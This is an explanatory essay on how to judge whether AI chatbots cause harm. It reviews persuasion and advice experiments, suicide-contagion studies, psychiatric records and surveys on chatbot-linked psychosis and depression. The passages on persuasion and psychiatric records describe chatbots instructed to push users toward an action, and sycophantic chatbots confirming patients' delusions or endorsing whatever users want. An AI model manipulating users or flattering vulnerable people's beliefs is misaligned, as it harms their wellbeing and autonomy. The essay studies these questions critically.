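Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is less certain than the AI's advantage, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The setting also favoured the AI. Canvassers usually win people over by talking, but here they had to type and could not paste in prepared text. The AI was the strongest performer from the earlier experiments and used a strategy that had already changed people's behaviour. The result is good evidence that an AI can outdo professionals in a typed conversation about £1. It doesn't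 show what would happen on a doorstep, or with money that people had earned and planned to spend.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another £1 and the same choice. They could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers. The original result still stands, because the charity already had the money. The follow-up matters more for behaviour that people must repeat, such as giving every month or taking a medicine.

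### How much does a null result show?

The experiment by Maier and colleagues seems to point the other way. People split a possible £97 prize with a charity, and neither AI nor human advice made a statistically significant difference to donations. How strongly this suggests that the advice did nothing depends on how small an effect the study could have detected.

The 95 per cent intervals around the average donations make this possible. The interval was £21.90 to £29.70 with AI advice and £26.20 to £34.50 with no advice. Such an interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the average, so the standard errors were roughly £2.00 and £2.10. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then

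√(2.00² + 2.10²) ≈ £2.90.

A study has the conventional 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect about 2.8 times its standard error. Here the standard error is £2.90, so the effect would have to be about £8.

An effect of £8 would be more than a quarter of the average donation without advice, so the experiment could easily have missed effects that matter. In the 2025 petition experiment, persuasive chats raised donations by 4.9 per cent of the bonus. The same share of £97 is about £4.75, which Maier and colleagues would have missed more often than not. They would almost certainly have detected the AI fundraiser's effect, which was 21.3 per cent of the bonus, or about £20 when converted the same way. These conversions are only rough, because people may treat a £1 bonus differently from a small chance of winning £97.

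People gave £4.60 less with AI advice than with no advice, with a 95 per cent interval from about £10 less to £1 more. The AI is therefore unlikely to have increased donations by much, but it could have cut them by a third. Maier and colleagues had been concerned that an agreeable chatbot would give people excuses for keeping the money, and this is the possibility the study does least to rule out.

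The comparison between AI and human advisers is more precise because participants in both groups stated a provisional amount before the conversation, and this amount predicted their final decision very well. Adjusting for it lowers the smallest difference the study could reliably detect to between £4 and £5. The same adjustment isn't possible for the group with no advice, because they went straight to a final decision. The advised groups therefore differed from that group in more than the advice. Some people may have felt bound to stick to the figure they had named, which would make any adviser look less influential.

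An average near zero can also hide large effects on a few people. Five of the 294 advised participants changed their donation by more than £50 after naming the provisional amount, and one person who talked to the AI changed it by £96. The study can't show whether the chats caused these changes, since people sometimes reconsider on their own.

On average, people reported slightly more change of mind from the AI's advice than from the human advice, but the donations show no corresponding difference. Participants' impressions are therefore not enough to establish whether the advice influenced their decisions.

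### Told to persuade or asked to advise

The chatbots' instructions may explain much of the contrast between these experiments. The petition and fundraising chatbots had a goal, and everything they wrote could push users toward it. Maier and colleagues told their chatbot that a user would ask for advice about a donation, explained the lottery and asked it to stay on topic, but did not tell it what the user should do.

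Without a goal, the chatbot seems to have adapted to the person. When the researchers asked the same model directly how it would split the money, it gave all £97 to charity in each of 20 attempts. When it suggested a sum in the conversations, the average was £36.70, close to the human advisers' average of £35.90. If an adviser mostly suggests sums close to what people already had in mind, the average donation will not change much, even if people find the adviser convincing.

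The studies also differed in the model, the sums and what people knew about their partner, so these differences could explain some or all of the gap in results. Maier and colleagues told participants whether they would talk to an AI or a person, whereas participants in the fundraising experiment did not know. To isolate the role of the instructions, researchers would have to assign the instructions at random within one experiment, with the same model, charity and prize.

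As evidence in a case of alleged harm, the petition experiments show that a chatbot can change behaviour when someone instructs it to promote a particular act. They don't estimate how often an ordinary assistant like Petra's changes the behaviour of users who come to it for help. An ordinary assistant could still influence users in a consistent way, for example if its training makes it endorse whatever they seem to want.

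### Why following advice is not an effect

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report a trial of ordinary advice in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. They recruited 2,302 British adults, most of whom discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had these discussions said they had followed GPT-4o's advice. The researchers conclude that such chatbots substantially influence behaviour.

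The percentage of people who follow an assistant's advice doesn't show how many acted because of it. Suppose an assistant advises 100 unhappy office workers to update their CVs, and 76 do. If 70 of them would have done so anyway, the advice caused 6 updated CVs, but if only 10 would have, it caused 66. In both cases 76 people count as having followed the advice, because the count includes everyone who was already going to do the same thing. An assistant could score very highly by working out what people intend to do and recommending it.

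In the trial's control group, who talked to the chatbot about their hobbies, 59.5 per cent of people also said they had followed its advice. The chatbot had made suggestions to them too, although its only instruction was to keep to the subject of hobbies.

People more often reported following advice about personal problems than advice about hobbies, and because assignment was random, the topic of conversation caused this 16-point difference. But the two groups were reporting on different advice. A person in one group might have followed a suggestion to speak to a manager, and a person in the other a suggestion to try a new board game. The difference therefore doesn't measure the effect of personal advice, such as how many people spoke to a manager because of the chatbot.

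To find out whether an AI's advice changes what people do, researchers could have the AI write advice for every participant but show it to only half of them, chosen at random. Later they would ask everyone whether they had done the specific thing the AI recommended to them. The answers from the half who never saw the advice would indicate how many people would have done it anyway.

The trial comes closer to this when it compares chatbots that had access to the person's details and questionnaire answers with chatbots that did not. Access raised the share of people who reported following the advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. Both groups discussed the same kinds of problem, so this is better evidence that a feature of the chatbot changed what people did, or at least what they said they did. The chatbot may also have given different advice when it had this information, perhaps suggesting things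 that were easier to carry out.

All of these figures are self-reported. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that people may misremember or give the answer they think is expected. A vague memory of the advice makes this worse, because almost any sensible step in the following weeks can count as following it.

The trial also shows that comparing people who followed advice with people who did not can mislead researchers about whether the advice was good. People who said they had followed the advice on personal problems reported a greater improvement in well-being than those who had not, but people who followed the hobby advice had at least as large an advantage. People who are ready to make changes may both act on suggestions and start to feel better for their own reasons. The randomised comparison avoids this confounding, and it found no lasting difference in well-being between people who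 discussed a personal problem and people who discussed a hobby.

The same caution applies to the finding that more than 60 per cent of people reported following advice even when the stakes were high. Luettgau and colleagues take this as a sign that users don't rely less on AI when more is at risk, but people who ask about a major decision may already have partly decided. The researchers did not assign the stakes, so the trial can't separate reliance on the AI from an existing determination to act.

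### Five days of advice

Most of the experiments above involved a single conversation, unlike Petra's five. *Tailored to you* reports a longer trial by Google DeepMind, in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another's had a summary of a survey the person had completed beforehand, and a third's had no personal information.

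The trial's measure of "advice uptake" recorded stated intentions, not actions. After each session, participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that they would act on that day's advice, but nobody checked whether they did. After the first session, people with the personalised chatbots agreed less than the others, by 0.34 points with the memory version and 0.39 with the survey version.

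The result for the memory version can't be due to memory, because on the first day the chatbot had nothing to remember. The researchers suggest that the instructions explain it, since both personalised chatbots received guidance on how to tailor their replies. Participants in experiments on AI models respond to everything that differs between conditions, including changes that a condition's name doesn't mention.

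On the fifth day the researchers did observe behaviour, in a task unrelated to relationships. Participants had to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip. They expected 10 cents for each valid use and another $2 if every use on the list was valid. An AI assistant offered 20 suggestions, half of them impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. Accepting an impossible suggestion would therefore suggest that a participant relied too much on the AI.

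People who had spent the week with a personalised chatbot accepted about as many impossible suggestions as the others. The differences were 0.12 with memory and 0.17 with the survey, both well within the range of chance. The memory group accepted about half a suggestion more from the plausible half of the list, but this finding was exploratory and not corrected for the number of tests. One advantage of the task is that participants believed invalid uses would cost them money, although the researchers paid everyone the full bonus. But the task is very different from deciding to leave a partner or a job, so it can't show whether personalisation makes people more likely to act on advice about either.

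In all three groups, people became more willing to act on the advice over time and came to see the chatbot as more useful and competent. The researchers attribute this to repeated exposure, which is plausible, but random assignment doesn't support it because every group talked to a chatbot every day. Dropout could also have contributed, since about one in ten people left between the first and last sessions and the analysis excludes them. To provide evidence about Petra's week, a trial would need a group who spent the five days without a chatbot, and a record of what people in every group went on to do.

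## Evidence from research on suicide contagion

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to a conversation that may lead them to suicide, as they can when the only risk is losing £1. Those who study whether news of one suicide leads to others have always faced this restriction, so they have built a causal case from death records and the dates of news stories. Anyone who studies whether chatbots contribute to deaths will face many of the same difficulties.

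The question of whether suicide can spread by imitation dates from 1774, when Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, a novel whose hero dies by suicide. Rumours spread that readers had copied him, and authorities in several places banned the book. In 1897, the sociologist Émile Durkheim accepted that some people were open to suggestion but thought imitation too rare to affect a country's suicide rate (Domaradzki, 2021, *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*).

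### Counting deaths after front-page stories

In *The influence of suggestion on suicide*, Phillips (1974) tested Durkheim's view and coined the term "Werther effect" for a rise in suicides after publicity about a suicide. He listed the suicides that reached the front page of the *New York Times* between 1947 and 1967, then compared the number of US suicides after each story with the number he would have expected without it.

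American statistics gave deaths by month, so he used the month of the story, or the following month if the story appeared after the 23rd. His expected number was the average for the same month in the years before and after. Comparing one November with other Novembers corrects for seasonal differences, and averaging the years on either side corrects for a steady rise or fall.

In November 1965, for example, newspapers reported the suicide of a Ku Klux Klan leader. The country had 1,639 suicides in November 1964 and 1,665 in November 1966, so

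expected suicides = (1,639 + 1,665) / 2 = 1,652.

The actual number was 1,710, which was 58 more than expected. One such month proves little, because counts of this size can easily be 50 above or below the expected number by chance. A second suicide also reached the front page that week, and monthly totals can't separate the effects of the two stories.

The pattern across all the stories is more convincing. Suicides exceeded the expected number in 26 of 33 comparisons. If the stories had no effect, rises and falls would be equally likely, and 26 or more rises would occur about seven times in 10,000.

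### From association to cause

Something other than the stories could still have caused these rises. Epidemiologists often address this problem with nine considerations that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965: the strength of an association, its consistency across studies, its specificity, its timing, whether a larger dose has a larger effect, plausibility, coherence with other knowledge, experimental evidence, and analogy with known causes. Hill did not mean them as a checklist. *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* quotes his warning that none of them can bring "indisputable evidence" for or against a cause.

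The strength of the association gives little support to the Werther effect. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* quotes Hill's argument that any rival explanation for the large excess of lung cancer among smokers would have to involve something so closely tied to smoking that it should be easy to detect. The excess of suicides in November 1965 was only 3.5 per cent, which a much less conspicuous influence could produce. The causal case therefore depends mainly on the other considerations.

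The timing of the suicides is consistent with the stories having influenced them. Phillips found no excess suicides in the month before a story, an excess in the month of the story, and a smaller one in the month after. When a story appeared in the first half of a month, 98 per cent of the two-month excess fell in that same month, compared with 47 per cent for stories that appeared later in the month. Ha and Yang (2021), in *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, tested the timing more precisely with daily South Korean records from 2005 to 2018. They found that suicides rose by 16.4 per cent within a day of reports that a celebrity had died by suicide.

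Phillips also found that suicides rose more after stories that received more publicity, which he measured by the number of days each story spent on the front page of the *New York Daily News*, then the country's most popular daily. The average excess was 25 suicides for stories that never appeared there, 29 for one day, 35 for two, 83 for three and 198 for four. This evidence is limited because only Marilyn Monroe's death received four days and only two others received three. Very famous people get more coverage, so the larger rises in these few cases could be due to fame, coverage or both.

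Differences in coverage between the two countries provided a kind of control group. When a story made the front page in New York but did not appear in the *Daily Mirror*, Britain's most popular newspaper, suicides in England and Wales were on average 2.7 per cent below the expected number. After the two stories that appeared in both papers, they were 13.5 per cent above it. There were only two such stories, but an American recession or a run of bad weather would not explain why British suicides rose only when British readers got the news.

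People who die by suicide after news of a suicide tend to resemble the person in the story. Ha and Yang found that people responded more strongly to the suicides of celebrities of their own gender, and *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention* (Sisask and Värnik, 2012) reports similar patterns by age and gender across several studies. Later deaths also disproportionately involve the reported method. A general rise in distress could increase suicides, but the increase would not ordinarily be concentrated among people of the celebrity's age and sex or in that method.

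Phillips himself considered other explanations. If grief for a public figure caused the rises, the deaths of presidents should have had an even larger effect, but suicides rose after five such deaths and fell after three. He also found no sign that coroners who had read the stories were reclassifying accidents or murders as suicides.

Durkheim suggested that publicity only hastens suicides that would have happened anyway. If stories brought deaths forward by a month or two, suicides should have dipped afterwards. Phillips found no such dip, but he could not rule out that the stories brought deaths forward by years.

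### How large is the increase?

*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 31 studies that compared suicides before and after real news coverage, and based its main estimates on the 20 with no more than a moderate risk of bias. A companion review, *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021), did the same for films and television drama. Both report rate ratios, which are like relative risks (the rate among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people) but use the population before the coverage or release as the unexposed group.

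| Portrayal | Outcome | Studies | Rate ratio (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News of a celebrity's suicide | All suicides | 14 | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) |
| News that included the celebrity's method | Suicides by that method | 11 | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) |
| Each additional news article about suicide | All suicides | 5 | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) |
| The drama series *13 Reasons Why* | Suicides among young people | 2 | 1.18 (1.09 to 1.27) |
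| Fictional portrayals | Suicide attempts | 2 | 1.33 (0.84 to 2.09) |

Suicides rose by about 13 per cent after news coverage of a celebrity's suicide, typically over four weeks, and suicides by the reported method rose by about 30 per cent. The 13 per cent figure does not by itself show whether coverage influenced a particular death. Ordinary coverage of suicide had no detectable effect, perhaps because it mixes harmful articles with protective ones.

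The 13 per cent figure is an average over events whose effects varied widely. *A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides* examined deaths in South Korea between 2005 and 2009 and found that suicides increased after only three of the 13.

An earlier meta-analysis by the sociologist Steven Stack counted how often studies found an increase, but did not pool their estimates of its size. Only 36 per cent of the findings, drawn from 55 studies, showed an increase. This does not rule out an effect, because small studies will often miss a true rise of 13 per cent, just as the donation experiment could easily have missed a difference of £5.

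### Forecasting the deaths that would have happened anyway

Phillips's expected number of suicides depends partly on the year after a story, when the story may still have had an effect. An interrupted time series avoids this problem. The researcher fits a model only to figures from before an event, forecasts what would have happened without it, and compares the forecast with what did happen. The forecast estimates the counterfactual for a whole population, not for one person.

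Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes (2018), in *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams*, applied this method to the American actor's death on 11 August 2014. They fitted their model to monthly suicides in the United States from January 1999 to July 2014. Its forecast for August was roughly

August 2014 = July 2014 + (August 2013 − July 2013) + corrections for recent forecasting errors.

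The model predicted 3,586 suicides in August, with a 95 per cent interval from 3,399 to 3,782. The actual number was 4,003. From August to December the model predicted 16,849 and the country recorded 18,690, an excess of 1,841. That is 10.9 per cent above the forecast. (The published figure of 9.85 per cent comes from dividing the excess by the observed number.)

To check the model, the researchers used it to forecast the same months of 2013, when Williams was still alive. A large excess that year would have suggested that the model was at fault, but the forecasts closely matched the actual numbers.

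They also forecast suicides separately by method. Suicides by the method that news reports had described were 32.3 per cent above the forecast, and suicides by all other methods together were 3.1 per cent above it. Deaths by other methods did not fall, as would be expected if the reports had changed only how people died and not how many.

Monthly suicides stayed near the top of the forecast range throughout 2015. The coverage may have had a very long effect, or the underlying rate may have begun to climb faster for unrelated reasons. If the rate was already climbing faster in late 2014, Williams's death does not account for all of the 1,841 excess suicides.

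Because the numbers in 2015 were high, the estimated excess also depends on the choice of method. Phillips's method, which averages August 2013 and August 2015, would give an expected 3,746 suicides for August 2014 and an excess of 257 instead of 417.

### Null and disputed results

Similar analyses found that suicides increased by about 10 per cent in Canada and Australia after Robin Williams's death. In *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*, Pitman, Fink and Whitley (2021) found no statistically significant increase. They counted 2,051 suicides in the two countries from August to December 2014, 5 per cent more than the forecast of 1,949.

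This is only weak evidence that the coverage had no effect. England and Wales have far fewer suicides than the United States, so chance variation is proportionally larger. The forecast for October ranged from 355 to 435 suicides, a margin of about 10 per cent either way, which is as large as the effect the researchers were looking for.

If the difference between countries is real, nobody knows the reason. Pitman and colleagues suggest that Williams may have been less popular in Britain, where *Mrs Doubtfire* earned $0.55 per head compared with $0.84 in North America. They also consider better crisis services and more restrained reporting, though other journalists strongly criticised the British coverage at the time.

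Results can also change when researchers add more years. *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicide* (1986) examined 38 broadcasts from 1973 to 1979. A total of 1,666 American teenagers died by suicide in the week after these broadcasts, compared with an expected 1,555, and the rise was larger when more networks carried the story. Kessler, Downey and Milavsky (1988), in the almost identically titled *Clustering teenage suicides after television news stories about suicides*, extended the period to 1984 and found no overall association. From 1981 onwards, teenage suicides fell after such broadcasts. An association may therefore not hold up in later data, even if it was stronger with more coverage.

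The evidence on fiction is much thinner. *The impact of suicide in television movies* (1986) found that suicide attempts by teenagers in the New York area averaged 14 in the two weeks before each of four television films aired and 22 in the two weeks after. In their 2021 review, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues judged that study to be at serious risk of bias and left it out of their main estimate.

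The strongest dispute concerns *13 Reasons Why*, a 2017 Netflix series about the suicide of a 17-year-old girl. Mental health organisations objected that the series showed her death explicitly and presented seeking help as futile. An earlier meta-analysis had found no evidence that people imitate fictional suicides, which would suggest that these objections were misplaced. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues respond that the meta-analysis combined laboratory experiments with population studies, treated symptoms of depression and deaths as comparable outcomes, and omitted several important studies.

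The review's estimate, an 18 per cent rise in suicides among young people, has weaknesses too. It comes from one American and one Canadian study of the same release, both led by members of the review team. The two studies adjusted for long-term trends, and the review also allowed for the month of publicity before the release. But anything else that affected young North Americans that spring could have raised suicides in both countries. The result supports concern about this series more than it supports a general claim about fiction.

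### Stories about coping

Media coverage may also prevent suicides. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whom three boys talk out of suicide.

*Is the narrative the message?* (Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, 2022) classified 6,367 articles available in Toronto between 2011 and 2014. It labelled 2,882 as potentially harmful because they described a celebrity's suicide, or someone else's suicide along with the method. It labelled 355 as potentially protective because they included something like a message of hope or a source of help and described no suicidal act. Suicides tended to rise or level off in the four weeks after potentially harmful articles and to fall after potentially protective ones.

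The large number of articles makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Four years have only about 208 weeks, so an average week had about 30 articles, all followed by the same deaths. Hawley and colleagues treated the articles as independent events. Editors may also have published hopeful pieces when suicides were about to fall for other reasons.

Researchers can run randomised experiments on protective stories because they expect participants to benefit. Braun, Till and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents*, randomly assigned 299 teenagers to watch either a video about a boy who sought help for suicidal thoughts or an unrelated video. Trials like this usually measure suicidal thoughts as a surrogate outcome for deaths. *Experiences of suicide survivors of sharing their stories about suicidality* cites a meta-analysis which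 found that such stories reduced suicidal thoughts, especially among vulnerable people.

Some evidence also comes from changes in what newspapers print. Sisask and Värnik describe Austrian studies in which one kind of suicide became less common after journalists adopted guidelines for covering it. Newspaper strikes remove the stories altogether. One study of strikes found no change in suicides, and another found a decrease among women.

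### Objections and replies

Most of these studies use population data, so they show that more people died by suicide after a story but not that those people had seen it. In *Suicide and the news and information media* (2018), Pirkis, Blood and colleagues applied five of Hill's considerations to 163 studies and named this as a main weakness of the evidence. They still judged the link causal for newspapers, partly because some studies of individuals point the same way, but they offered only "cautious support" for television, where such studies are lacking.

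*A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides* replies to the objection with a survey of people who had attempted suicide after one of the Korean deaths. Of these, 89.2 per cent had seen the coverage, and a quarter of those who had seen it said it had influenced them. Exposure was common in this group, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether it was more common than among other people. The second figure relies on people's own accounts of what influenced them, and the persuasion experiments give reason to doubt such accounts.

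Publication bias is a more serious concern for the size of the effect. Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, and both meta-analyses found signs of this. Every study in Sisask and Värnik's review that found no association dates from before 1990, and they warn that later researchers may not have reported null results. Researchers may also choose to study the celebrity deaths after which suicides visibly rose. The Korean study examined 13 celebrity deaths and found an increase after only three, so the true average increase could well be below 13 per cent.

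Another event could also have caused any single rise in suicides. Fink and colleagues admit that they can't exclude this for August 2014, though they think it unlikely because news reports about suicide peaked just after Williams died. Repeated rises answer this objection better, because a different coincidence would have to follow each story and increase suicides especially by the method in the news.

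### What carries over to chatbots

The 13 per cent figure describes publicity about a famous person's suicide, so it can't be applied to chatbot conversations, which usually contain no such person to imitate. The research still makes it plausible that words can affect whether vulnerable people die, and that the effect depends on what is said.

These methods only partly carry over to chatbots, because a front-page story reaches the public on a known date, whereas chatbot users start private conversations at different times and may continue them for months. A time series could still help when a company changes its chatbot for everyone at once, but only if the effect were very large. Suppose a change raised the suicide rate by 13 per cent among users, who made up a tenth of the population and previously had an average rate. National suicides would rise by 1.3 per cent, or about 47 deaths in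 a month like August 2014, which is well within that month's forecast margin of nearly 200 either way.

A conversation log shows exactly what a person read and when, which media research has struggled to establish from the start. It also measures the dose, or amount of exposure, which Sisask and Värnik thought would be hard to determine online. But users decide how long they talk to a chatbot, while the number of days a story stays on the front page is set by editors. Distress can therefore affect both whether people use a chatbot and how long they talk to it, and this confounding is a central problem for studies of chatbot users.

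When Pirkis and colleagues reviewed research on the internet, they had to broaden their idea of exposure, because people online search for material and join discussions instead of just receiving a broadcast. Chatbot users shape their exposure even more, since the replies depend on what they have written. A despairing reply may echo the user's own despair, so a resemblance between the chat and what the person later did is weaker evidence of influence than a resemblance between a news story and a stranger's death.

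*When severe violence becomes a script* (Mohiyeddini, 2026) gives an example of how persuasive resemblance can be. At Andrea Yates's 2002 trial for drowning her children, an expert witness said that a television episode with a similar plot had aired shortly before the killings, and the prosecution suggested that she had copied it. No such episode existed, and an appeals court overturned the conviction in 2005.

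Mohiyeddini, in a paper on mothers with psychosis who kill their children, proposes a stricter rule. An investigator should infer influence only from a change that is dated after the exposure, involves details specific to the story, and is not readily explained by the person's earlier state. Nobody has yet tested this rule, but it suits chat logs well. Suppose the assistant suggested that Petra leave without working her notice, an idea absent from everything she had written before, and her resignation letter the next day included it. That would be good evidence that the assistant shaped how she resigned, but much weaker evidence that she would otherwise have stayed. If Petra had raised the idea herself and the assistant had repeated it, the match between the log and the letter would be little evidence of influence.

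## Evidence from people who already use chatbots

Few researchers have seen the private logs of people who came to harm. Most of the evidence about ordinary users comes from newspapers, doctors' notes and questionnaires. Nobody assigned these people to use a chatbot, so researchers need another way to estimate what would have happened without it. News stories don't include such an estimate, but the best observational designs come fairly close to an experiment.

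### Press reports and case reports

Many news stories describe someone who talked to a chatbot for weeks and then died by suicide or became psychotic. People with psychosis lose touch with reality, often through delusions (false beliefs they keep despite clear evidence against them).

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026), a review in *JMIR Mental Health*, analyses 71 news articles about 36 cases. Two coders recorded the cause each article gave for the harm and the evidence it offered. Of the 61 articles they could classify, 45 attributed the harm mainly to the AI's behaviour and 8 to the company or its design choices. Only 4 of the 71 mentioned an alternative explanation, and more than half did not say whether the person had a history of mental illness.

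Journalists were more careful in their wording. They mostly described the chatbot's role as "alleged" (33 articles) or wrote that it had "contributed to" the harm (14). Only five articles used "caused", and those five did not have the best evidence. One relied on chat logs, two on relatives' testimony, and two on other or unclear sources.

The review counts articles, and several articles can describe the same person. Suicide death was the outcome in 35 of 61 articles, which doesn't mean that most of the 36 people died. Lawsuits also affect which cases become news. Of the 45 articles with information about legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit, and families are more likely to sue after a death and when the chat log appears to implicate the chatbot. Someone whom a chatbot talked out of suicide is unlikely to appear in such a sample. The review acknowledges that media reports can't establish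 causation, yet it concludes that chatbots "can become catalysts for psychiatric decompensation", which a study of newspaper articles can't support.

Features shared by the reported cases are hard to interpret for a similar reason. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous names conversations of thousands of messages and a belief that the chatbot is sentient as risk factors, because both often appear in public reports of harm. To show that they raise the risk, a researcher would also need to know how common they are among users who come to no harm.

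Doctors writing case reports can draw on the patient's medical history. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors saw the chatbot as one of several interacting factors that affected the patient's behaviour and engagement with treatment, but not as the primary cause of the psychosis. A journalist who had only the chat log might have given a simpler explanation. But the doctors couldn't observe the same patient without the chatbot, so their view of its contribution is a clinical judgement.

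### Psychiatric records

Searching the records of a whole health service avoids journalists' selection of dramatic cases. A team led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard did this in the Central Denmark Region, whose psychiatric services cover about 1.4 million people. Petrova (2026) reports in *AI and mental health* that the team searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings in more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025.

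The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 of these patients. The most common problem was worsened delusions, in 11 cases. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or questions about self-harm, and five involved eating disorders. The researchers also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

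The 38 patients make up 0.07 per cent of everyone in the records, but the true share harmed by chatbots could be higher or lower. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and mentioned them in the notes of only about one patient in 430, so the search probably missed many users. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the 38 might have deteriorated just as much without a chatbot.

The number of notes that describe possible harm rose over the period. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among the staff who write the notes. More patients were probably using chatbots too, which would increase the count even if the risk to each user stayed the same. Tracking notes about harmless use would provide a partial check. If harmless and harmful mentions both doubled, wider use and greater awareness could explain the whole rise. A rise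 in harmful mentions alone would strengthen the case for a growing danger, although news stories about chatbot harm might also lead staff to ask about harm in particular.

Østergaard argues that enough is now known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. This is a reasonable precaution, but the 38 cases have no comparison group, so the argument relies heavily on the proposed mechanism that a chatbot's sycophancy may confirm a patient's delusions. Chat logs could help test this. *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, from the University of California, San Francisco, describes the university's plan with Stanford University to compare patients' logs with their treatment records. Researchers could then check whether a delusion appeared in the patient's messages before the chatbot first endorsed it.

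### OpenAI's count of users in distress

OpenAI has published much larger numbers. In 2025 it estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 per cent, or about 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania (cited in Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026, *An Echo Chamber of One*).

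Each of these figures is a prevalence, the share of a group that has some condition at a given time. A prevalence cannot show an effect without a comparison. If 1.2 million of these users would have been planning suicide that week had ChatGPT never existed, then ChatGPT had no overall effect on the number. If 1.5 million would have been, ChatGPT reduced the number by 300,000, and if 900,000 would have been, it increased the number by 300,000. OpenAI would have published the same figure in all three cases.

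Comparing OpenAI's figure with a national survey would not show whether ChatGPT affected its users' suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT's users differ from any one country's population, and answering a survey question about suicidal thoughts is different from writing about them to a chatbot. People may also turn to ChatGPT because they are in crisis, which would raise the rate among users even if the conversations helped them.

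OpenAI could better estimate the model's effect by randomly assigning users to different versions and comparing the rates of alarming messages. A higher rate would not necessarily mean that more people were suicidal, though, because users might disclose more to a version they trusted more. The existing figures still help in judging scale, since even a small effect on 1.2 million vulnerable people would matter.

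### Surveys at one point in time

With surveys, researchers can compare heavy users with light ones, because the respondents include people who came to no harm. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) analysed answers from 952 Americans aged 18 to 25. On a screening questionnaire about unusual experiences and the distress they cause, 28 per cent scored at elevated risk of psychosis, though only a clinician can confirm this.

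Young people at elevated risk were no more likely than the others to have tried generative AI. Among those who had, 53 of the 241 at elevated risk used it several times a day, compared with 60 of 604 at low risk. Researchers often report such comparisons as an odds ratio. The odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not, so here

odds ratio = (53 / 188) / (60 / 544) ≈ 2.6.

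The elevated-risk group was also more likely to report having "discovered hidden or secret truths about the world through AI" (17.8 per cent compared with 3.6 per cent).

Heavy chatbot use might cause unusual beliefs, but a young person who already feels lonely or suspicious of others may turn to a chatbot because it is always available. Sleeplessness could contribute to both heavy use and unusual beliefs. Buck and Maheux acknowledge that their survey can't distinguish these explanations.

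People's reasons for using AI provide some evidence, but it isn't decisive. Psychosis-risk scores correlated more strongly with use for emotional support (0.33) than with use for automating tasks (0.15). This could be because distress led people to seek support, or because emotional conversations did more harm than practical ones. Part of the link between risk and beliefs about AI may also come from overlap between the questions, since someone who thinks that others are plotting against them will tend to report this both on a general questionnaire and on one that mentions AI.

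It is also unclear whether AI use leads to depression or depression leads to AI use. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025. The odds of at least moderate depression were about 30 per cent higher among people who used AI daily than among other people. The researchers adjusted their main estimates for characteristics such as age, income and education, but they did not know how depressed people had been before starting to use AI. They describe their results as "equally consistent" with depression leading to AI use.

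If AI use caused depression, we might expect the heaviest users to have the most symptoms. On a depression scale from 0 to 27, people who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, while those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. The difference between these two groups of users could be due to chance, so it is only slight evidence against a causal effect.

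How people use AI may matter more than how often they use it. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no association between overall use and depressive symptoms after adjustment. Students who used AI for companionship or programming had slightly more symptoms, and those who used it to search for information had slightly fewer. Programming help seems unlikely to cause these symptoms. Students with heavy workloads may use more AI for coding and also feel worse, and similar confounding could explain the companionship result.

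### Emulating a trial that nobody ran

Researchers who follow people over time can measure their depression before and after the period of chatbot use. They can then apply target trial emulation, which means analysing observational data as much like a randomised trial as possible. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) divides the method into two stages. Researchers first design the trial they would like to run, then reproduce each part of it with the data they have.

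Suppose she wants to know whether starting to use a chatbot makes people depressed.

1. She writes the protocol for an imaginary trial. It would recruit adults who had not used a chatbot in the past six months, randomly assign them either to start using one several times a week or to carry on without one, and measure their depression six months later.
2. In her data, she finds people who would have been eligible on a particular date, called time zero.
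3. She puts them into groups according to whether they started using a chatbot at time zero, without using any later information.
4. She adjusts for differences between the groups at time zero, such as earlier depression, because no coin flip has balanced them.
5. She follows both groups from time zero and compares their depression scores six months later.

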